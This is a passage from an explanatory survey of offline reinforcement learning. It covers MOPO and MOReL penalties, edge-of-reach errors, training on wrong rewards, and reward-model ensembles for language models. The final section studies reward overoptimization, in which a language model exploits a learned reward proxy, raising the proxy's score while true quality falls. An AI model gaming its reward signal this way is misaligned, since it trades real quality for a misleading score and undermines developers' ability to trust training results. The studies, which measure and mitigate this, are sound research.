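They also can't calculate u, because that would require the true dynamics. MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts:

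u(s, a) = max over i of ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖,

where Σᵢ describes the width of network i's Gaussian. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also measures predicted noise rather than disagreement between the networks, and Chua and colleagues had warned that a network's predicted width can take arbitrary values for unfamiliar inputs. An overview of the field, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says that MOPO-style methods typically use ensemble disagreement, which isn't quite what the original did.

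The penalty nevertheless raised the average score from 23.5 to 36.7 and outperformed MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was Hopper's medium-expert data, where the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7. MOPO was weak on the medium datasets, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the actions there vary too little to train a good model.

"MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization" also tested whether an agent could learn a task that its data didn't show. With recordings of HalfCheetah running and a new reward for jumping, MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. With a reward for Ant running at a 30-degree angle, MOPO's return was 2,531 and MBPO's was 14.

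### MOReL's halting state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide states and actions into known and unknown ones. Their practical test uses the largest disagreement between any two of four models:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖,

where fᵢ is model i's prediction of the next state. If this exceeds a threshold, the simulator moves the agent to a state called HALT, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step and can never leave. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, entering HALT is worth −100.

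Yu and colleagues suggest that their softer penalty has the advantage of letting an agent take a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar states. In MOReL, a single action over the threshold ends the useful part of the rollout.

The theory assumes that the model's error is at most α for every known state and action. A policy's return in the pessimistic simulator can then exceed its true return by at most 2γ · R_max · α/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the distribution of starting states. So if the model is accurate on known states, exploiting it gains a policy little. The cost is that MOReL may miss a good policy that passes through unknown states. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

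2R_max / (1 − γ) · E[γᵀ],

where T is the number of steps before the optimal policy first reaches an unknown state or action. For R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 73 if T is 100, but only 1.3 if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can do much better.

The table gives some of the D4RL scores from the two papers, with the average over all 12 datasets. CQL is the model-free method that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions.

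| Dataset | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 | 10.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 | 86.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium replay | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 | 46.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 64.4 | 54.9 |

MOPO's average here is 36.6 because Kidambi and colleagues list a slightly lower score for one dataset. MOReL also trains its policy with a policy-gradient algorithm instead of SAC, so its lead over MOPO doesn't show that halting works better than a penalty.

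When Kidambi and colleagues removed the halting state, their agent still often did as well as earlier offline methods. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its real return could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model. With the halting state, learning was stable, and the agent's return in the model never rose far above its real return.

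### Failure with a perfect model

According to MOPO's theory, a better model needs a smaller penalty, and a perfect model needs none. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of training unchanged. The simulated robots move deterministically, so the true dynamics produce no disagreement or predicted noise, and the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and similar methods become zero.

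The table shows results for MOBILE, the strongest penalty method in the comparison. MOBILE penalizes the spread between the value targets that different models produce. RAVL is Sims and colleagues' own method. Each score averages six runs.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
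| HalfCheetah, medium replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

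With the perfect model, MOBILE's average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5, and its score fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets. HalfCheetah was much less affected. It was also the robot on which TD3 did as well without taking the minimum over its critics.

Sims and colleagues also improved the model gradually by mixing its predictions with the true next states and rewards. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, MOPO failed as the predictions became more accurate, even with a retuned λ.

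The result may not apply to MOReL as Kidambi and colleagues built it. Sims and colleagues list MOReL among the methods whose penalty becomes zero, but in their experiment they trained SAC on short rollouts. MOReL instead used a policy-gradient algorithm, and it often learned reasonably well without its halting state.

### Values that no update corrects

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to MOPO's short rollouts. The theory assumes that the agent trains on full episodes in the simulator, but in practice MOPO stops each rollout after a few steps and uses the critic to estimate the remaining return.

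In a simple example, a robot can move one cell per step along a long corridor of numbered cells. The dataset covers cells 0 to 10, and every rollout starts in one of these cells and lasts five steps.

1. A rollout that starts in cell 10 can reach cell 15, but only on its fifth and last step.
2. The replay buffer therefore contains the step from cell 14 to cell 15, but never a step that starts in cell 15.
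3. The target for moving forward from cell 14 is r + γ · Q(15, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in cell 15.
4. No update ever trains Q(15, a′). Its value is whatever the neural network happens to extrapolate from other cells.
5. If that value is too high, the error enters the estimate for cell 14, then cell 13 and so on. With γ = 0.99, 95% of it reaches cell 10.
6. The actor learns to head for cell 15, so more rollouts end there.

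Cell 15 is an edge-of-reach state, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. The agent never acts from such a state, so training never corrects the error in the state's value estimate.

The error can also compound over rounds of training. Suppose the rewards are zero and the network always extrapolates a value for cell 15 that is 2% above its estimate for cell 14. Each round then multiplies both estimates by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, so after 1,000 rounds they are about 17,000 times as large. If the extrapolated value were less than about 1% higher, both estimates would shrink instead.

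This is the model-based counterpart of the out-of-distribution actions that cause SAC's errors on fixed data. Simulated rollouts supply data for the policy's own actions, but because they are short, they also introduce states from which the agent never acts. When MBPO runs online, the robot can eventually walk to cell 15, which then becomes a starting point for new rollouts, whereas an offline agent's starting points never change.

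### What the rewards and a small test show

Without a penalty, the critics' value estimates on D4RL grew past 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of a constant reward is 100 times that reward, so a model would have to predict rewards of about 10⁸ per step to account for these estimates. Sims and colleagues checked the rewards that the agent received in the learned model.

| Dataset | Reward per step in the model | Reward per step under the true dynamics |
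|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The agents weren't finding actions that the model wrongly predicted to be rewarding. A model can also predict ordinary rewards but impossible states, which the critics then overrate. That error can't explain why the agents also failed under the true dynamics, where every simulated state is possible.

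Sims and colleagues then built a two-dimensional task in which each action moves the agent by a chosen amount. Full episodes lasted 30 steps, but the agent trained on 10-step rollouts under the true dynamics. The agent improved for the first 25 epochs, then began to aim for states where the critic's values were untested. After about 160 epochs it reached the edge-of-reach states, and from then on the value estimates grew without limit. The final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge.

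To test the explanation, they replaced the critic's values with correct ones only at edge-of-reach states. These made up just 0.4% of the states the agent encountered in training, yet correcting their values solved the problem completely. This test is more direct evidence than the D4RL scores because it changes only the values thought to cause the failure.

### RAVL moves the pessimism to the critics

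Correct values aren't available in practice, so Sims and colleagues' method, reach-aware value learning (RAVL), uses an ensemble of critics. It removes the penalty on the dynamics model and trains every critic towards

y = r + γ · min over i of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

SAC-N uses this same target on fixed data. RAVL adds EDAC's diversity term to keep the critics from extrapolating in the same direction, and RAVL uses ten critics on most datasets. In the two-dimensional task, the critics disagreed much more about edge-of-reach states than about others, so taking the minimum lowered the overestimated values.

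In EDAC, the minimum over the ensemble lowers the value of actions that differ from the recorded ones. RAVL has simulated data for the policy's own actions, so the same minimum mostly penalizes states that rollouts reach only at the end. A RAVL policy can therefore move further from the recorded behaviour.

RAVL averaged 96.0 over the nine datasets with the true dynamics, compared with 93.8 with a learned model. Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of the diversity term for the true dynamics, raising it from 1 to 200 on Walker2d's medium-expert data. So RAVL can work with a perfect model, but the results don't show that one setting would keep working as a model improves.

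RAVL's advantage is less clear with learned models. It averages 77.3 over 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, 76.0 for EDAC, which has no dynamics model, and 70.3 for MOPO, which was tested on a newer version of the data. RAVL's gains over EDAC come mostly from HalfCheetah. Overall, RAVL trained about 70% faster than MOBILE.

### A safeguard that works for another reason

Penalties on model uncertainty helped a lot on D4RL, which is puzzling if model errors weren't the main problem there. Sims and colleagues suggest that the penalties happened to lower the values that needed lowering. Models are usually less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. In the corridor, a penalty on cells 11 to 15 would make walking towards cell 15 less attractive, even if the model predicted every step correctly.

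They measured the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics, which was 0.49 on Hopper, 0.43 on Walker2d and 0.27 on HalfCheetah. These correlations are modest, so MOPO's penalty is at best a rough substitute for pessimism about the critics. The case for an accidental benefit depends more on the failures under the true dynamics.

A safeguard can thus work for a different reason than its designers gave, and fail once the problem it was designed for shrinks. By MOPO's theory, a team with a very accurate model could safely reduce the penalty, but doing so would remove the protection the agent's critics depended on. Good benchmark scores couldn't reveal this, because the penalty was active in every test. Sims and colleagues found the flaw by training the agent under the true dynamics, where there is no model error to penalize, and checking whether it still needed help.

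Model errors can still matter. Sims and colleagues note that the edge-of-reach problem dominates on the D4RL robots because learned models of them are highly accurate, but that other tasks may combine both problems. When they applied RAVL to robots observed through camera images, it did better with a penalty on the dynamics model than without one. Kidambi and colleagues' agent also became unstable without its halting state, and a short-rollout SAC critic cannot have been the cause because the agent did not have one.

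### Longer rollouts and less conservatism

Another remedy is to simulate for longer, so that the return depends less on the critic. After k steps, the critic's estimate has a weight of γᵏ in the return. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after five steps, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500.

*Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) tested this on neural fitted Q-iteration, an offline form of Q-learning. The standard algorithm was unstable, and only 3.8% of its training iterations produced a successful policy. Replacing the bootstrapped values with returns from model rollouts made learning much more robust.

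*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also favours long rollouts because they reduce the reliance on bootstrapping, and accepts the edge-of-reach explanation. Its Bayesian algorithm, NEUBAY, has no explicit penalty for uncertainty. Each model in an ensemble represents one possible version of the environment, and an agent with memory can use its observations to infer which version it is in, instead of avoiding whatever is uncertain. Long rollouts bring back the compounding errors that led Janner and colleagues to shorten them, so this approach needs models that stay accurate for many steps.

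*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies pessimism by ending a rollout when the model becomes too uncertain and giving the final state a value of zero. This is equivalent to a milder version of MOReL's halting state. The fixed value keeps an untrained estimate out of the target. But the method makes this correction only where it detects uncertainty, so an accurate model with short rollouts could still leave edge-of-reach states uncorrected.

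*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) builds pessimism into the dynamics model by training it to predict next states whose value is close to the lowest among a set of plausible next states. The paper proves that the critic's estimates stay bounded during rollouts if both the model's error on simulated data and the difference in value between the true next states and the other plausible ones are bounded.

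Uncertainty penalties are also still used on physical robots, whose dynamics are harder to predict than a simulator's. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) subtracts a MOPO-style penalty from the reward and trains the policy with proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

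## Offline agents trained on wrong rewards

The recorded rewards were correct in the offline experiments discussed so far, and pessimism was needed only to counter errors in the critics or the dynamics model. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the recorded rewards with wrong ones. The resulting agents often still performed well when measured by the true reward, and sometimes outperformed agents trained on it.

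### Zero, random and negative rewards

Li and colleagues kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the reward at every step in one of three ways: with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. They then trained agents on the relabelled data and scored them by the true reward.

They compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and both train a critic to rate the policy low while still roughly fitting the recorded data. IQL and CQL are popular in practice. The fifth, Decision Transformer, is a sequence model that predicts which action would come next in a recording with a given return. They trained about 16,000 agents, including tuning runs.

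The table shows ATAC's scores on seven of the 15 D4RL datasets, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
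| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Hopper's true reward is 1 for every step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negative reward therefore penalizes staying upright and moving forward. Yet on the random data, the agent trained on the negative reward stayed up for an average of 959 of 1,000 steps, compared with 79 for the agent trained on the true reward.

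The other algorithms gave mixed results. Decision Transformer scored between 62 and 64 on Hopper's medium data whichever reward it received, perhaps because it doesn't explicitly maximize returns. IQL's score also changed little on that data, but on the medium replay data it fell from 61.0 to 16.5 or less with wrong rewards. CQL's score on Walker2d's medium data fell from 81.4 to between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong rewards.

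CQL's collapse probably had little to do with the wrong rewards. For Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues had also removed from the relabelled data the steps in which the robot falls, so that falling would take the agent outside the data. When they removed those steps but kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1. They suggest that CQL's targets became less stable without final states.

The same control partly explains why ATAC scored lower on Hopper with the true reward than with wrong ones. On the random data, deleting the falls raised its true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8, about the same as its scores with the zero and random rewards. On the medium data, the true-reward score after deletion was 88.1, still slightly below the scores with all three wrong rewards.

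The wrong-reward agents also had some help from the true reward. For every algorithm except Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward type, and kept the setting that scored best on the true reward. A designer with only a wrong reward couldn't do this.

They also tested 15 Meta-World tasks. Each dataset had ten episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from a noisy version of it, and the agents had to reach goals that weren't in the data. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negative ones, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning. On another insertion task, hand-insert, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with zero rewards.

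### A grid world with a key and lava

Li and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a small grid world. Reaching a key gives a reward of 1, touching lava gives −1, and every other move gives −0.01. An episode lasts up to 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there until the end.

The data contain 100 identical episodes in which the agent takes the best route to the key and 400 identical episodes in which it runs into lava. Recording stops as soon as the agent touches lava. Behaviour cloning copies the most common action, so it walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm, takes the best route to the key and gets a return of 0.92, whether it is trained on the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

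PEVI estimates values backwards from the last step. If an action appears n times in the data at a given step, PEVI subtracts β/√n from its value, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the data contain no action from a state at that step, PEVI gives the state a value below the lowest possible return.

Suppose β is 0.1, every reward is zero, and the lava episodes end at step 5. The data contain no actions after that, so PEVI gives the lava state a value of −2.6. The route to the key continues to step 20. Each of its actions occurs at least 100 times, so the penalties add up to at most 0.2, and the route is worth about −0.2. PEVI's policy therefore goes to the key, even though the rewards do not favour it.

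With the negative reward, touching lava gives +1 and reaching the key gives −1. The value of the lava state falls to −3.6, because the lowest possible return is now −1. The lava route is worth about −2.6 and the key route about −1.1, so PEVI still chooses the key.

The information about the task comes from the decision to stop the recordings at the lava. Only the good path is recorded in full, and pessimism makes the agent prefer paths that the data cover to the end.

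### The constrained problem

Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, although nobody programmed the constraint into it:

maximize V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0.

Here r̃ is the reward recorded in the data, whether or not it is correct, and V_r̃(π) is the expected discounted sum of this reward under policy π. The function c(s, a) is 1 if the data never contain action a in state s, and 0 if they do. V_c(π) is then the expected discounted number of steps at which the state-action pair is missing from the data, and the constraint requires this to be zero.

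The proof uses the set of all reward functions that agree with r̃ on the recorded steps and take any value between −R and 1 elsewhere. The recorded data can't distinguish these functions, so a pessimistic algorithm must find a policy that does nearly as well as possible under each. One of them heavily penalizes every step outside the data, so a policy that does well under it must almost never leave the data. Stronger pessimism corresponds to a larger R. The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and versions of MOReL and MOPO, among others, but not IQL, CQL or Decision Transformer.

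The constraint applies to the whole path. Behaviour cloning in the grid world takes only recorded actions until it reaches the lava, where the data end. A policy that solves the constrained problem has to avoid recorded actions that later lead to states outside the data.

### Positive data bias

Staying in the data helps only if the policies that stay there are good. Let r be the true reward and π* the best policy under it. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards if

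V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

for every reward r̃ in the set and every policy π that solves the constrained problem to within δ. "Within δ" means that the policy's value under r̃ is at most δ below the constrained optimum and V_c(π) is at most δ. O(δ) stands for a term that shrinks in proportion to δ. A small ε means a strong bias, and at ε = 0 the bias is infinite.

The guarantee also assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then learns, with high probability, a policy π̂ that satisfies

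V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι),

and the probability that it has left the data, averaged over time with discounting, is at most ι. Under some technical conditions, ι approaches zero as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

The definition already assumes that every near-solution of the constrained problem does well by the true reward, so the guarantee is useful only when that assumption holds. Li and colleagues prove that it holds under several conditions. One is that the best policy collected all the data, since staying in the data then means behaving like that policy, whatever the reward. Another is that every recorded step has a true reward within ε′ of the maximum. A policy that stays in the data then loses at most ε′/(1 − γ), or 1 out of a possible 100 if ε′ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99.

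In most Hopper and Walker2d datasets, longer episodes have higher returns because an episode ends when the robot falls. All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't distinguish good episodes from bad ones. The Meta-World data had a length bias only because Li and colleagues marked success as a final state, which counts as staying in the data forever, while failed episodes stopped after 500 steps. If they hadn't marked success this way, all the episodes would have had the same length and generally no positive bias.

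They also propose a way to measure the bias:

estimated bias = best return / (best return − lowest return under the three wrong rewards).

If the best score is 100, the measure calculated from ATAC's results is about 12 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. It is infinite if the agent achieves the best return even with the worst of the three rewards.

### Wider data need a better reward

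Hopper's medium replay data contain more varied behaviour than its medium data. With the true reward, ATAC benefits from this variety, scoring 84.8 on the medium data and 101.5 on the replay data. With the negative reward, its score falls from 91.5 on the medium data to 48.1 on the replay data.

PSPI's results on the replay data show that pessimism can still keep the robot upright when the reward is wrong. The robot stayed up for all 1,000 steps with either reward, but scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the negative one. Both agents collected the full bonus for staying upright, so nearly all of the gap must come from forward motion. The data evidently included ways to stay upright without going far, and the negative reward favoured them.

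In HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the recorded episodes score from 0 to nearly 100 and all last equally long. Trained on wrong rewards, ATAC scored 41 to 46, below the recorded average of 64.4.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found a similar dependence on the reward in job scheduling. Its agents learned well from broad data produced by random schedules, with a reward that exactly tracked the time needed to finish all jobs. The advantage of random data shrank or reversed when the reward no longer matched this objective or when the data lacked complete trajectories.

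This limits how much pessimism can help when the reward proxy is flawed. If the proxy overrates some behaviour in the data, the agent can pursue that behaviour without leaving the data, so the constraint doesn't stop it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimism also can't correct systematic errors in value estimates where data are plentiful, because those errors don't show up as uncertainty.

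### Choosing what the data leave out

A designer can use the survival instinct by deleting unwanted behaviour from the training data. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 Safety Gymnasium datasets, in which simulated robots incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest without a safety constraint. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks. The best specialized algorithm for each task, which had access to the costs and the limit, stayed within it on seven. On the four circling tasks, however, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

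Data can also favour the wrong behaviour, and an agent may then learn it even with a correct reward. Suppose the grid-world recordings had stopped at the key without marking it as a final state, while the lava episodes ran for all 20 steps. With the true reward and β = 0.1, PEVI would value the route to the key at about −12 and the lava route at about −1.3, so the agent would walk into the lava. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the data no longer include the agent staying at the key.

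Li and colleagues warn of this problem but don't test it. In their example, the recorded decisions are biased by race or gender. An offline agent trained on them may reproduce the bias, and relabelling the data with a better reward can't easily correct it.

### Wrong rewards as a test of benchmarks

An offline agent with a good D4RL score may have learned little from the reward, so Li and colleagues recommend also training every algorithm on wrong rewards. Later work has used this test mainly in preference-based reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of recordings. If agents score as well with zero rewards as with the true ones, a good score is not evidence that the learned reward is accurate.

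*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports two reference scores for every task, one from IQL trained on the true reward and one from IQL trained with every reward set to zero. It notes that offline algorithms largely ignore the reward when the data contain only expert demonstrations.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found that a reward learned from preferences gave much lower returns than the true reward on two walking-robot tasks. This shows that an imperfect reward can seriously harm performance when an agent learns from recorded data. It isn't a direct test of pessimism, because their agent selects a behaviour from representations it has already learned without rewards.

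Other researchers choose datasets on which the reward matters. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets because random or constant rewards fail on them. The earlier Meta-World results don't contradict this, because they depended on marking success as a final state. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the test with all three wrong rewards on each of its datasets and treats a dataset as unsuitable if agents still do well on it.

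Some earlier papers had noticed parts of the effect. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) attributed it to algorithms that stay close to the recorded actions, which produces expert behaviour if an expert made the recordings. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that giving unlabelled data a reward of zero often worked well, and analysed when the resulting bias is acceptable. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) found that agents trained with zero or constant rewards did surprisingly well on many D4RL tasks. Their performance dropped significantly on Maze2D, where the recorded agent travels to randomly chosen goals, so a new agent can't learn where to go by staying close to the data.

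## Reward model ensembles in language model training

Li and colleagues used wrong rewards on purpose, but developers of language models have no correct reward to use, because nobody can write a formula for how good an answer is. Instead, they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to score well on this learned proxy, whose errors it can exploit. Since 2023, several teams have tested whether an ensemble of reward models prevents this.

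### Learning a reward from comparisons

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each and a record of which response a person preferred. The reward model gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

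These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Two reward models can therefore fit the data equally well even if one scores every response to a prompt 10 points higher than the other. The minimum of the two would then always be the lower-scoring model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the scores for the two responses in each preference pair towards zero.

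Developers can use a reward model in two ways. Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged, generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the language model itself. The reward then normally includes a penalty for leaving the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

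where π is the current language model, π₀ is the starting one and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the subtracted term is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. For best-of-n selection, the usual formula for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for 64 responses and 8.4 for 12,500.

Best-of-n selection is subject to the optimizer's curse in its original form. If 12,500 responses are equally good and their scores have Gaussian errors, the approximation from the first section gives an average error of 3.9 standard deviations for the highest-scoring response.

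### Gold rewards and overoptimization

The reward model's scores can't show whether the responses are improving, and asking people at every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model picks the better response in each pair, and smaller proxy reward models train on its choices. The gold model then scores the responses of a language model optimized against a proxy.

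As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d · (a − c · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and c depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks where log d = a/c − 1 and is gone where log d = a/c. The second distance is e times the first, so about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak wipes out the whole improvement.

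Larger proxies and more training data reduce overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence but produced no measurable gain in the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for it.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula describes how often these models' responses win, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

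### Three rules for combining reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model to test ensembles of five proxies. All five start from the same pretrained network and train on the same data. They differ only in the random starting weights of the last layer and in the order of the data. With k reward models, the three rules for combining their scores are

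mean: (1/k) · Σ rᵢ(x, y)

worst case: min over i of rᵢ(x, y)

variance penalty: mean − λ · (1/k) · Σ (rᵢ(x, y) − mean)².

The last rule resembles a lower confidence bound but subtracts a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation, so it penalizes large disagreements much more heavily than small ones.

In the following example, the true scores are 2.0 for response A, 1.5 for B and 1.0 for C, and λ is 0.5.

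| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| C | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B because one model badly overrates it, while the two pessimistic rules correctly pick A. When C is added, every rule picks it, although it is the worst of the three. The worst-case rule is safe only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

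### What the ensembles achieved with simulated raters

Coste and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to write two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between the two responses. The proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Because human raters often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, the researchers also made a second version of the data with 25% of the gold model's choices reversed.

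With best-of-n selection among up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat a single reward model, by up to 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The mean overoptimized with noisy labels, but the worst case and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization with either kind of label.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in policy training. Without a KL penalty, PPO overoptimized even against the two pessimistic rules, though less than against a single reward model. With those rules, a small penalty (β = 0.01) was enough to stop overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as strong (β = 0.2), and the language model then improved much less.

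Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between the five reward models during PPO with noisy labels. It grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean reward, but by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Training on the mean evidently moved the language model towards responses that only some of the reward models overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this.

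Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three. Larger proxy reward models and more data improved the results further, and the ensemble still helped when the proxies were nearly as large as the language model. Most of the PPO results come from a single run per setting, but the main comparison averages three runs.

Sharing most of the network can reduce the computation an ensemble needs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave one reward model three output layers and reported much less overoptimization than with a single output. Ensembles with shared layers had been unreliable on the ant mazes, so this result may not extend to harder tests.

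The gold model also makes the problem easier in one respect, because randomly reversed labels favour no particular kind of response, whereas human raters can share a habit such as choosing the longer answer. If the gold model has such a habit, the simulation treats it as true quality and does not count it as an error when a proxy learns it.

### Members that differ in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, with different starting weights and different samples of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare "pretrain ensembles" of five models with different pretraining to "fine-tune ensembles" of five models that share it.

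The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with their source. For the news summaries, the reward model was trained to judge factual consistency instead of preference.

The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on the first two tasks. If one model chose a response, models with the same pretraining also scored it highly, while models with different pretraining scored it significantly lower, even at the largest size.

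Disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning moved the language model away from its starting point, as pessimism requires.

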